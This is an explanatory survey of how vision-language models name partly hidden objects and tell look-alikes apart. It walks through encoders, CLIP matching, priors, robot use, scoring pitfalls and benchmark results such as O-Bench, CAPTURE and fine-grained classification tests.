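# How reliably vision-language models recognise partly hidden objects and tell look-alikes apart

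## How a vision-language model names an object, and where hiding and resemblance interfere

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, or a score for how well an image and a text match. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. People use VLMs to describe photographs and answer questions about them, and robots and software agents increasingly act on the names that VLMs give to objects in front of a camera. Those names are less reliable when another object hides part of the one being named, which is called occlusion, or when the object looks much like something else, as a toy car looks like a car.

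When a model misnames an object, any answer that depends on the name becomes unreliable. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) gives the example of a blind person who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat. If the model mistakes a deadly destroying angel for a white button mushroom, its knowledge of toxicity doesn't help, because it applies that knowledge to the wrong species.

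### From photograph to word

A photograph, 1,000 pixels on each side, shows a toy car on a kitchen table with a cereal box in front of the car's rear half. Someone gives the photograph to a VLM and asks what is behind the box.

The software first cuts the photograph into small squares called patches. Claude models use patches 28 pixels a side, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, so this photograph becomes 36 rows of 36, or 1,296 patches. OpenAI's documentation gives a patch size of 32 pixels a side for GPT-6 Astra, which gives 1,024 patches for the same photograph. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that researchers often study because its design is simple, shrinks the picture to 336 pixels a side and then cuts it into 576 patches.

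Shrinking an image leaves fewer patches to show each object. Suppose the whole car would cover 280 by 140 pixels of the original. At Claude's patch size, that is 50 patches, and the visible half fills 25. After LLaVA-1.5 shrinks the image, the whole car fills about 23 patches and the cereal box hides half of them, so the model has to recognise the toy car from about 11 of the image's 576 patches.

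The vision encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers, often called a visual token. Vo (2026) explains in the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* that the encoder refines each list using the others, so that each one reflects both local detail and the whole picture. The numbers for a patch showing the bumper therefore also depend on the tabletop and the box.

Many encoders come from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, and CLIP's matching principle explains a good deal about what they keep. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts. During training it receives a batch of images with their captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) draws this as a square table of products, I₁·T₁, I₁·T₂ and so on. Training raises the entries where image and caption belong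 together and lowers the rest. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's plain-language account, describes the task as finding an image's true caption among 32,768 candidates. To classify a picture afterwards, a user writes the possible names as captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and takes the closest:

predicted name = the k that maximises (I · Tₖ) / (‖I‖ ‖Tₖ‖)

Here I is the list of numbers for the image and Tₖ the list for caption k. This training gives the encoder little reason to preserve distinctions that captions seldom make. OpenAI reported that the 2021 model, CLIP, struggled to tell apart car models, aircraft variants and flower species. The formula also returns the best match among the candidate names even when none fits well, so the choice of names affects the result. In one of OpenAI's tests, CLIP put about 32.3% of pictures of people aged 20 or under into offensive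 categories such as "criminal". Adding "child" to the candidate names cut that to about 8.7%.

In a VLM that writes answers, a connector, usually a small network, converts the encoder's lists into the language model's format. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that the tokens leaving the connector for a picture of a car do not decode as "car". They become closer to readable words only as they pass through the language model's layers.

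The language model receives the image tokens and the tokens of the question as one sequence, an arrangement that *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) presents as typical. It then generates the answer piece by piece, each piece coming from a probability distribution:

p(answer) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | v₁ … vₘ, question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The v's are image tokens and the t's are answer tokens. The answers "A car" and "A toy car" diverge at a single step, right after "A". The formula does not ensure that the image tokens outweigh what the language model has learned about which word usually comes next.

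### Missing evidence and evidence that fits two names

Most of the information about an object is in the image tokens for its location. Neo and colleagues showed this for LLaVA-1.5 by blanking chosen tokens, which meant replacing them with an average token that carries no content. Blanking the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, made 72% of previously correct descriptions wrong. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, ran the same kind of experiment on a newer model, InternVL-3.5. It named 83.3% of the objects in intact pictures, 33.2% when the object's tokens were blanked, and about 83% when a similar number of random tokens were blanked.

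That remaining third is surprising because both teams had excluded pictures where the model named the object from its surroundings alone. The encoder had probably already spread some information about the object into neighbouring tokens. Widening the blank area by two tokens cut the figure to 20.7%. A cereal box in front of the car differs from this experiment in that the hidden half never reaches the encoder, so no information about it can spread to other tokens, but the other half stays visible. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues blanked only the core of each object and left its rim, accuracy hardly changed (81.9%), though here too the encoder had processed the whole object beforehand.

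Removing evidence from the picture itself gives a cleaner comparison. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA answered 300 yes/no questions about pictures with increasing amounts blacked out. Accuracy fell from 94% on normal pictures to 88% at a blackout level of 0.5 and 78% at 0.75. Nearly all of the loss came from the model answering "no" more often when the object was present. It recognised 92% of the objects present in normal pictures and 61% at 0.75, while it still correctly answered "no" at least 95% of the time when the object was absent.

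Resemblance works differently. Every patch of the toy car may be in plain view, and the patches may still fit "car" almost as well as "toy car". Bayes' rule shows why the result is nonetheless so similar. A VLM does not carry out this calculation explicitly, but the rule is a convenient way of keeping accounts:

P(toy | patches) / P(car | patches) = [P(patches | toy) / P(patches | car)] × [P(toy) / P(car)]

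The last factor is the prior, which is how likely the model considers each name before it sees the picture. Suppose cars are 20 times as common as toy cars in the training data. In full view, moulded wheels and a visible screw might make the patches 100 times as likely for a toy as for a real car, so the odds favour "toy car" by 100/20, or five to one. If the cereal box hides the screw and a wheel, the remaining patches might be only four times as likely for a toy. The odds for "toy car" are then 4/20, which favours "car" by five to one. A more realistic replica in full view would have the same effect. Hiding and resemblance both shrink the first factor towards 1, so the prior determines which name the model gives.

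The cereal box is itself evidence, because no real car is smaller than one, and a person would probably settle the matter on that ground. The patches contain this clue too, but a model may not use it. There is good evidence that learned expectation can override what the picture contains. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) slightly altered familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo. Leading models of the time missed the extra stripe, and averaged 17.05% on counting questions across seven kinds of picture. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21.09 points, which suggests that surroundings can strengthen a wrong expectation as easily as a right one.

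Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, call this "training prior dominance". For example, models asked how many legs are visible on a three-legged peacock often answer two. To find out whether the models were unable to count the legs or had the ability but did not use it, they put 16 example pictures with correct answers before the question. For the largest model, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 27.2 points on pictures that contradicted expectation and by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This difference is hard to explain unless much of the evidence was already inside the model. Smaller versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the pictures that contradicted expectation.

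These tasks were counting legs and identifying colours, shapes, directions and positions. None of them involved naming an object, so applying the results from peacocks to toy cars is an inference, though a reasonable one. Examples can help a model use evidence it already has but isn't using, but they can't supply the visual detail that is missing when a box hides half of a car.

Information can also be lost between the encoder and the answer. Ghosh and colleagues tested both VLMs and the encoders inside them on fine-grained recognition, or naming the exact kind of object within a broad category. The VLM Molmo scored 68.4%, while its CLIP encoder, used alone as a matcher, scored 86.7%. The best model they tested, Qwen2-VL, scored 4.6 points below its encoder. A wrong name is therefore only weak evidence that the encoder failed to tell two look-alikes apart.

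### Naming, noticing, completing and choosing

Phrases such as "handles occlusion" and "recognises the object" cover several different abilities. To name the toy car behind the box, a model may need to see only a headlight and a wheel. Recognising that part of the car is out of view is a separate ability, because a model could answer "car" correctly while treating the front half as a complete object. Working out how many wheels the car has, or how far it extends behind the box, requires amodal completion, which means inferring the whole from the visible part. This draws on general knowledge of cars as well as on the picture. Deciding whether the object is a toy car, a real car or a toy van requires choosing between similar candidates. Tests of real things against toys measure this last ability, often with nothing hidden.

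Naming a partly hidden object, judging its full extent and noticing that part of it is hidden are separate abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. A robot that must pick up a car partly hidden by a box needs the car's name to find it and its full extent to grip it. If the robot is to move the box first, it also needs to notice that the box is hiding part of the car.

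For the amount of hiding there is a standard measure, the occlusion rate, which Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, define as the hidden pixels of an object divided by the pixels of the whole object:

occlusion rate = hidden pixels / (hidden pixels + visible pixels)

If the toy car's full outline would cover 30,000 pixels and the box hides 15,000 of them, the rate is 50%. The rate depends only on how much area is hidden, not on how important the hidden parts are. A box over the rear half and a box over the front half can both give 50%, even if only one leaves visible the screw that helps identify the car.

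### What a robot does with the name

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies robot models by their output. It reserves the term vision-language-action model (VLA) for a model that generates robot actions, often built by adding an action component to a VLM. In practice, a robot may use a VLM in three places, and misnaming an object causes different problems in each.

A VLM used as a planner takes in camera images and generates instructions for other software. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) includes a prompt for such a planner. The VLM receives the current images, the task and a memory of earlier steps, and must return a single spoken-style command that a two-armed robot can finish within ten seconds. If the planner misidentifies an object and writes "pick up the toy van", anyone reading the command can find the mistake, but the rest of the system may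 carry it out perfectly and fetch the wrong object.

A VLA has no such line of text between picture and movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's VLA as converting vision and language into motor control. Given "pick up the toy car", it moves the arm, and an observer can only infer from the arm's path which object it treated as the car. Robot trials score the choice of object separately, as the language following rate, because a robot can reach for the right object and drop it, or successfully lift the wrong one.

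The VLM can also check whether a step succeeded. Google DeepMind (2026) lists success detection among the specialities of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, and Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* does the same for its successor, from both images and video. According to Parada, ER 2 plans the steps, coordinates with the VLA and tracks progress until the task is done, which lets the robot correct itself when a step fails. This works only if the VLM recognises the failure. If the same VLM plans and checks the task, and it mistakes a toy van for the car at the start, it may well repeat the mistake when it checks the result.

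### How to read a score

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose a test has 100 photographs, 80 of real cars and 20 of toy cars, and asks which of the two each one contains. A confusion matrix sets out the true kinds against the answers (the numbers here are invented):

| | Answer "car" | Answer "toy car" |
|---|---|---|
| Real car (80) | 77 | 3 |
| Toy car (20) | 13 | 7 |

The accuracy is (77 + 7)/100, or 84%. Chance level, the score expected from guessing, is 50% with two options, but a program that answered "car" every time, without any picture, would get 80%. The matrix shows that the model gets 96% of the real cars right but only 35% of the toys, which is below chance. With 50 of each in the test and the same accuracy on each type, the model would have scored about 66%.

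This is a practical concern. LLaVA, given no image at all in *Seeing without Looking*, answered "no" to every question and earned 50%.

Which wrong options a test offers matters as much as how many it offers. Ghosh and colleagues turned a test with 102 kinds of flower into five-option questions, using a separate CLIP-type model to pick the four wrong names that best fitted each picture. Guessing would earn 20% instead of about 1%, but the CLIP encoder's score rose only from 75.2% to 78.3%, because nearly all of the difficulty was in telling the right flower from those few look-alikes.

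A human baseline, the score people get on the same questions, helps show whether a model scores low because it is weak or because the test is unfair. On O-Bench, an image test of occlusion by Liu and colleagues, three volunteers averaged 89.6, while the best of 22 models scored 62.2 and guessing would score 35. Three people give only a rough baseline, but the 27-point gap is far too wide for unanswerable questions to explain.

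## Picture tests with partly hidden objects

Picture tests of occlusion fall into two groups. In the first, the model has to name an object from its visible part, and the best models do about as well as people, sometimes better. In the second, it has to answer questions about the hidden part or say whether anything is hidden, and many VLMs score little better than guessing.

### Naming what is still visible

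Zhu, Tang and Yuille found in 2019 that people cope with occlusion much better than neural networks do. They tested five kinds of vehicle, mostly behind artificial occluders, and used networks that were already dated. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues pointed out these weaknesses in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) and ran a better comparison. They cropped 23 kinds of object from videos in which things actually pass in front of one another. Twenty people each classified 200 crops, and the team excluded the two weakest participants. The table gives the percentage of crops named correctly.

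| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin (2021) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| VGG-16 (2015) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
| CompositionalNet | 67.9 | 54.3 | 44.0 |

Swin, an image classifier, came within three percentage points of people's accuracy at every level of occlusion. Each level had only 184 pictures, so gaps of that size could be chance. CompositionalNet did worst, although its designers built it specifically to handle occlusion. On the full test set, all the models lost accuracy at roughly the same rate as more of the object was hidden, so models that were good at naming fully visible objects were also good at naming partly hidden ones.

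None of these models had learned from text, so Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, added models that had. They took photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as dogs and cars, and scattered circular masks over them, leaving 7% to 100% of each picture visible. Twenty-seven people each completed 896 trials, in which they saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, then a pattern that cut off further viewing, and then chose a category. The team gave the same pictures to 24 networks, some trained on images alone and others, including CLIP models, on images paired with text.

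On the heavily covered pictures, the CLIP-type models beat the human average, while the accuracy of most networks trained on images alone fell steeply. CLIP-type models confused dogs with bears and trucks with cars, as people do. Image-only networks often answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the picture showed, probably because the round masks resemble parts of clocks and bottles. The two best models' mistakes matched people's only about half as well as people's mistakes matched one another's.

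This is good evidence that a small visible part can be enough to name an object, but much weaker evidence that models see hidden objects better than people do, because a 200-millisecond view is a severe handicap. Tousi and colleagues think the time limit probably kept people from making full use of context. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, showed 165 people pairs of pictures for 150 milliseconds each and asked whether both contained the same kind of object. People got 7% wrong even when nothing was covered, and 13 to 15% wrong when stripes covered part of the first object. Kassaw's participants had about 18 seconds per picture and did slightly better than the best model. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the time limit surely explains some of the models' lead in the flash experiment.

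The models also had an advantage because all 24 had trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the test pictures came from another part of the same collection. Pictures from a robot's camera would not match the training data as closely. Fine-tuning turned the CLIP models into classifiers with a fixed list of labels, so the experiment did not test a VLM that answers in words. One image-only network trained on more than 100 million pictures also beat people, so the experiment does not prove that language made the difference. The amount of training data could explain much of the result.

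### When the names are closer together

Sixteen everyday categories are easy to tell apart from almost any fragment, but military vehicles are harder because some, such as the T-72 and T-90 tanks, share most of their outline. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on such vehicles in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, using about 50 photographs of each of 18 types. They covered 0% to 100% of each picture in grey, in steps of 5%, using five patterns. "Slide" is a solid block that extends across the picture from left to right, "bars" is six vertical strips, "grid" is randomly placed squares, "rain" is thin streaks and "snow" is dots one to three pixels wide.

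To compare models they used a normalised area under the curve (NAUC), which is the average accuracy over all levels of cover divided by the accuracy with no cover:

NAUC = (1 / A₀) × (1/20) × Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) / 2, for i = 0 to 19

Here A₀ is the accuracy on the uncovered pictures and Aᵢ the accuracy after i steps of 5%. Guessing earns one in 18, or 5.6%. A model that started at 81% and declined in a straight line to guessing would have an NAUC of about 53%, so higher values mean that accuracy holds up for a while before it drops. These are the results for four models that had no training on the vehicles and worked only from their names, in percent:

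| Model | Accuracy uncovered | Snow | Rain | Grid | Bars | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (2021) | 34.8 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 64.5 | 54.5 | 74.8 |
| CLIPA-L | 55.6 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 69.0 | 71.9 | 76.0 |
| PE-Core-L | 81.0 | 60.4 | 62.2 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| PE-Core-G | 88.5 | 71.4 | 69.3 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 78.6 |

CLIPA and PE-Core are later models that use CLIP's matching principle with better data and training. The first column matters most in practice. The original CLIP misnamed about two-thirds of the vehicles even when nothing was in the way, so occlusion is a secondary problem for that model. Its NAUC values are respectable partly because they are divided by a low starting accuracy.

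The kind of cover strongly affects a good model's accuracy. With 80% of the picture covered, PE-Core-L's accuracy fell by 21.6 points to about 59% behind bars, and by 60.2 points to about 21% behind rain. A likely reason is that a solid edge across half the picture leaves the encoder's patches on the other side untouched, whereas fine dots over half the picture damage nearly all the patches. Maps of the regions that influenced the answer fit this explanation. Behind a solid edge, these regions stayed on the visible part of the vehicle. In rain, they began to drift into the background at 20% cover, and at 70% most of them lay off the vehicle.

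Kassaw and colleagues had found something similar with older classifiers, which lost much more accuracy than people when objects were behind fences or leaves. The cereal box in front of the toy car is the kind of cover that models handle best, and they would do worse with a wire basket.

The percentages in the vehicle study give the hidden share of the whole picture, not of the vehicle. Covering 30% of a picture may hide the whole front of a tank or only trees. O-Bench and robot tests such as *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) measure the hidden share of the object itself, so their figures can't be compared directly with these. Each vehicle test ran only once, on about 30 pictures per type, so differences of a few points mean little.

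Van Woerden and colleagues fine-tuned CLIPA-L on 16 pictures of each vehicle. When they trained only a new final layer, accuracy on uncovered pictures rose from 55.6% to 84.0%, but accuracy at 30% snow was 43.1%, compared with 49.1% for the model with no extra training. Adjusting the whole model gave 93.3% on uncovered pictures and matched or beat the original model at every level of snow. Someone who adapts a CLIP model to a warehouse's products by training only a final layer, and then tests it only on unobstructed photographs, would see a large improvement and miss the new weakness.

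### The cover as a distraction

Grey masks hide parts of an object and add almost no new detail, whereas real occluders have leaves, edges and labels that a model can mistake for parts of the object. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) separated the effect of hiding the object from the effect of adding this detail. They covered up to 90% of each photograph in a set of 196 car models, using either plain grey or real foliage, smoke or rubble. Foliage and rubble did the most damage, followed by smoke and then grey. With foliage and rubble, the image regions that most influenced the classifier also shifted from the car to the occluder. The classifier used the DINOv2 encoder, which learns from images without text, so the result may not carry over exactly to CLIP.

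Colour has less consistent effects. King and colleagues covered objects with stripes that were black, a colour from the object or a colour from the scene. People did slightly worse with scene colours than with black (85.5% against 87.4%). Most transformers, the type of network inside most recent VLMs, showed a similar trend. Older convolutional networks did worst with black.

Kassaw and colleagues ranked 14 models on real occluders and on five artificial kinds, such as black boxes and pasted objects. The rankings were nearly the same each time, so artificial covers are a reasonable way to find out which model is better. They don't give a good estimate of how often a model will fail in a real kitchen, and grey ones probably make the failure rate look too low.

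CLIP's success on ordinary photographs probably depends partly on the objects' surroundings. *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) includes a test in which CLIP had to name partly hidden objects from 80 everyday categories after the researchers had placed each one on a white background. CLIP's scores ranged from 21.1 to 49.3, depending on the set of pictures and the measure, far below what the flash experiment would suggest. The low scores reflect both the missing part of each object and the missing background, so the test does not show how much each contributes.

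### Questions about the hidden part

O-Bench, the occlusion test by Liu and colleagues, has 4,588 questions about 1,365 pictures. To know what the hidden parts looked like, the team started with photographs in which the target was fully visible and then added an object to cover part of it. GPT-4o suggested a plausible object for the scene, and an image generator produced it on a transparent background. Software then pasted it in at ten random sizes and positions, and GPT-4o picked the most natural result. People selected the final set by hand from 40,000 such composites.

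O-Bench excludes pictures with blurred edges or absurd sizes, and those in which the occluder hides so much of the target that it is unrecognisable. Most of its questions also name the object, as in "Is the bottle partially occluded?", so O-Bench does not measure whether a model can name it. A low score means that the model failed at something else, on pictures in which people could still tell what the object was.

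There are five tasks. The table breaks down the scores of people and of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in percent correct.

| Task | Example | Guessing | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two objects | Does the sailboat partly hide the building? | 50 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Noticing occlusion | Is part of the bottle hidden? | 50 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| Describing the whole | Which of four similar descriptions fits the complete sign? | 25 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
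| Reasoning from the whole | How many tyres does the truck have? | 25 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
| Estimating the occlusion rate | Is 5–10% or 10–15% of the van hidden? | 25 | 32.5 | 79.0 |

Averaging the five gives the overall scores of 62.2 and 89.6. The second row is the most surprising because the question sounds easy. On it, 15 of the 22 models scored between 38.5% and 57.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Their main error was answering "no" when part of the object was hidden.

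Part of this could come from a bias towards answering "no" rather than a failure to see. LLaVA leaned towards "no" on blacked-out pictures too, and a model with that bias would do badly on any yes/no question whose answer is often "yes". But when open models had to choose a range for the occlusion rate, where "no" was not an option, 61.1% of their wrong answers were too low. This suggests that they also underestimate how much is hidden.

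In the description task, the wrong options differ from the right one mainly in the hidden part, so recognising the visible part doesn't help much. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden and 36.8% when at least 40% was, compared with 25% for guessing. For a sign with a wheelchair symbol, 44% hidden, only one of the 22 models chose the correct description. People averaged 91.3% on this task, so the visible part usually contains enough to work out the rest, for instance by continuing a curve or completing a symmetrical shape.

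Liu and colleagues ran three models with their "thinking" mode on and off, and found that longer reasoning added only 5.1 to 5.3 points to the overall score. Claude 4 Opus with thinking scored 51.2, still below Gemini 2.5 Flash without it, at 54.5. The gains may have been so small and so similar because reasoning about a picture cannot restore details that the model never extracted from it. InternVL3 also stopped improving with size, scoring 51.2 with 38 billion parameters and 51.0 with 78 billion.

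*MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked ten VLMs about an essential part that had been removed from a familiar object, with nothing covering the gap. The models tended to report the part as present. In some cases they explained the gap as occlusion or as the edge of the photograph, and in others they described features of the missing part. Extra reasoning made little difference. Guo and colleagues present this as a small diagnostic test, not an estimate of how common the error is. Still, the results fit with those of O-Bench, where models also described a complete, ordinary object when part of it was hidden.

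### Counting behind a cover

In *CAPTURE*, Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can count objects when some are completely hidden. They chose 924 photographs of objects in regular arrangements, such as cups in a four-by-four grid, and covered some of the objects with a black box. They also made 1,250 simpler pictures of dots and squares. They told the model to assume that the pattern continues behind the box and to give the total number of objects.

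The error measure compares the answer with the true count:

error = 100 × |true count − answer| / (true count + answer)

In one photograph there were 19 bottle caps and GPT-4o answered 23. The error is the difference between the two numbers divided by their sum, which is 4/42, or 9.5%. A response without a number counts as a 100% error. The table gives average errors, so lower is better.

| Model | Photographs, uncovered | Photographs, covered | Drawings, uncovered | Drawings, covered |
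|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| InternVL2 | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Molmo | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |

Three students tried 100 covered photographs and 100 covered drawings. Their errors were 3.8% on the photographs and 0.9% on the drawings, while the models averaged 26.8% and 15.0% on the same pictures. Most of the models' error on the photographs is present even without the box, because the models are bad at counting. The box adds 6.3 percentage points on average, and only 1.4 for GPT-4o.

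Other results in the same study better isolate the effect of hiding objects. Asked to count only the hidden objects in the photographs, GPT-4o had an error of 26% and Molmo one of 97%. Molmo normally counts by pointing at objects, which it can't do when they are behind a box. On the drawings, error grew with the number of hidden objects and much less with the total number. Pothiraj and colleagues also gave three of the models the positions of the visible objects as text, which cut the average error on covered photographs from 25.7% to 17.3%. Adding the positions of the hidden objects cut it to 10.0%. This suggests the models had about as much trouble seeing the visible objects as inferring the hidden ones.

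The researchers also report that models are overconfident when objects are hidden, but they tested this only on Qwen2-VL. They measured its confidence both by asking the model to state it and by posing each question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up. Confidence was generally lower where errors were larger, as it should be, but on some groups of covered pictures the model was confident and its errors were large. This is limited evidence about one 2024 model and doesn't prove that VLMs in general are overconfident.

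A counting test with regular patterns also covers only a narrow range of scenes. Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Through Occlusion*, argue that a model can extend a neat grid without being able to handle the irregular clutter of ordinary scenes. If they are right, the models' trouble with neat grids is stronger evidence of weakness, but CAPTURE doesn't measure how well they would count loose cutlery in a full drawer, where even a person may be unable to infer the true number.

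### What newer models have shown

All the VLMs tested in O-Bench and CAPTURE have successors, but no scores for 2026 models appear to have been published on either test. Arib and colleagues reused CAPTURE's photographs, but only to compare specialised counting programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 62.2 may therefore not describe current models, and it is unclear whether they have closed the gap.

The nearest substitute is the test in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026). It used virtual rooms in which a piece of furniture stood between the camera and a target, hiding part or nearly all of the target. The questions were whether the target was visible, where it was, whether it was nearer than another object and which of the two was larger. When less than 5% of the target was visible, the correct answer to the last three questions was "Cannot determine". For partly hidden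 targets, human reviewers kept only the questions they could answer from the picture.

| Model | Correct when the picture settles the question | Correct when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 32.3 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 43.7 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 59.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3 | 51.4 |

GPT-5.4 answered more of the answerable questions than GPT-4o, but it gave a definite answer to most of the unanswerable ones. Improvement on answerable questions therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on unanswerable ones. Zhang and colleagues made GPT-5-mini more cautious on both kinds of question by telling it to check first whether the target was visible. Its score on unanswerable questions rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its score on answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%.

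The models did well, however, when asked only whether the target was visible, probably because this is easier than O-Bench's question about hidden parts, where results were close to a coin toss. Better models can't be the whole explanation, because three of the eight had also been tested on that O-Bench question and scored between 46% and 57%. When a wardrobe is completely hidden behind a cabinet, there is no wardrobe in the picture. But a bottle whose lower third is behind a book still looks like a bottle, and to notice that something is missing, a model has to compare the visible part with the whole shape.

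*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) also studied shape completion, comparing 15 vision encoders and 30 larger models, 23 of them closed commercial ones, with human data. One of its two tests concerned closure, people's tendency to see an incomplete outline as a whole figure. As the title says, the more accurate models were less like humans, so higher scores on tests like those above don't show that a model completes shapes the way a person does.

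### How both groups of results can be right

Pothiraj and colleagues wrote that they expected VLMs to do well on CAPTURE because such models were already good at classifying single occluded objects. But the study they cited, by Kassaw and colleagues, tested image classifiers, not VLMs. Pothiraj and colleagues also did not account for a difference between that task and CAPTURE.

Suppose a box hides the rear half of a car, and the model must choose from 16 names, including car, dog and clock. A car differs from a dog nearly everywhere, so almost any visible part would be enough to decide, and the model doesn't need to work out what is behind the box. In O-Bench's description task, the four options fit the visible half almost equally well but differ about the hidden half, so the model can only choose between them by working out how the object continues.

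CLIP's training may widen this difference. The caption of a photograph of a half-hidden car will usually mention a car but seldom mention that half of it is hidden, so training encourages the encoder to represent half a car and a whole car alike. This helps it name the car but makes it worse at detecting that part of the car is hidden. This is an inference from how CLIP works, and none of these studies tested it directly.

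CAPTURE provides some direct evidence that a model can recognise a partly hidden pattern but still count its objects less accurately. Qwen2-VL recognised whether the objects in CAPTURE's drawings formed a rectangle, a triangle or a circle in 88% of uncovered pictures and 86% of those partly covered by a box. But its error in counting all the objects in the arrangement rose from 6.6% on the uncovered drawings to 11.7% on the covered ones.

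However, the two groups of tests also involved different kinds of models. The naming results come mostly from encoders working as classifiers or matchers, while O-Bench and CAPTURE used complete VLMs that answer in words. Ghosh and colleagues found that VLMs can name objects less accurately than their own encoders do, so some of the gap between the two groups' results may arise in the steps between the encoder and the answer. None of these studies asked the same VLMs, about the same pictures, both what the object is and what its hidden part looks like, which would be needed to separate the effect of the questions from that of the models.

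Whether a question is about naming the object or about its hidden part also depends on the list of names to choose from. A box can cover almost any part of the object without harm if the choice is between a car and a dog. But if the choice is between a car and a toy car, and the box covers the one screw that tells them apart, naming the object becomes a question about the hidden part.

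## Picture tests with closely similar kinds

The list of names to choose from matters just as much when the whole object is in view. Almost any VLM can pick "Keeshond" for a photograph of that fluffy grey dog if the other options are "teapot", "bridge" and "lorry". The choice requires much more knowledge if one of the options is "Samoyed", a similar breed. *African or European Swallow?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 called a Keeshond a Samoyed and then accurately described Samoyeds.

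### From photograph collections to test questions

Most fine-grained tests reuse collections of labelled photographs built to train and test image classifiers. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) lists the standard ones, including CUB-200-2011 (200 bird species), Stanford Cars (196 models), FGVC-Aircraft (100 types) and iNaturalist (a very large range of species). Others cover 102 kinds of flower or 37 breeds of cat and dog. The collections are public, so a VLM's training data may include some of the photographs, which could inflate its score.

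Geigle and colleagues argue that the question "What is this?" has no well-defined answer for such a photograph. "Dog", "spitz" and "Keeshond" are all true of the same picture, and a Keeshond is also called a Wolfspitz or Dutch Barge Dog. They therefore gave the model four names to choose from, one of them right. To keep the question hard, they had a CLIP model score every name in the collection against the photograph and used the three highest-scoring wrong names.

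This shortens the list without making the question much easier. The CLIP model that picks the options would itself name the photograph correctly only if

s(right name) > s(highest-scoring wrong name)

where s is its match score. The highest-scoring wrong name is always among the four options, so for this model the short list is exactly as hard as the full one. Another model benefits from the short list only when it would otherwise have chosen a name that the picker ranked low. This explains why OpenAI's CLIP gained so little when the flower test offered five names instead of 102.

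The choice of picker could also bias the test against VLMs that share its weaknesses, so Geigle and colleagues used a picker whose encoder was not in any of the VLMs they tested. On the resulting questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.7% for aircraft and 46.9% for car models, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### One model with easy and hard options

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on the same 625 photographs, one from each of 625 ImageNet categories, changing only the wrong answer options between tests.

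| Wrong options | Correct (%) | Mistakes in 625 |
|---|---|---|
| Three random names | 99.6 | 2 |
| Three names with similar meanings | 95.9 | 26 |
| Three kinds that an image classifier often confuses with the right one | 90.7 | 58 |
| All 999 other names | 74.7 | 158 |

With random options GPT-4o looks almost perfect. With options chosen for resemblance, it makes about 25 times as many mistakes on the same pictures.

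The two middle rows differ because things with similar names don't always look alike, so an image classifier's past mistakes are a better guide to look-alikes than a language model's comparison of meanings. For a computer keyboard, the language model chose "typewriter keyboard", "keyboard space bar" and "laptop computer", which are hard to rule out. For a lens cap, it chose "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are about as easy to rule out as random names.

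The last row is closest to ordinary use, where nobody narrows the choice to four. Models occasionally give a name that isn't on the list, but this seems to explain little of the drop. When Kisel and colleagues converted such answers to the nearest listed name, on a larger set of pictures, GPT-4o gained only about one point.

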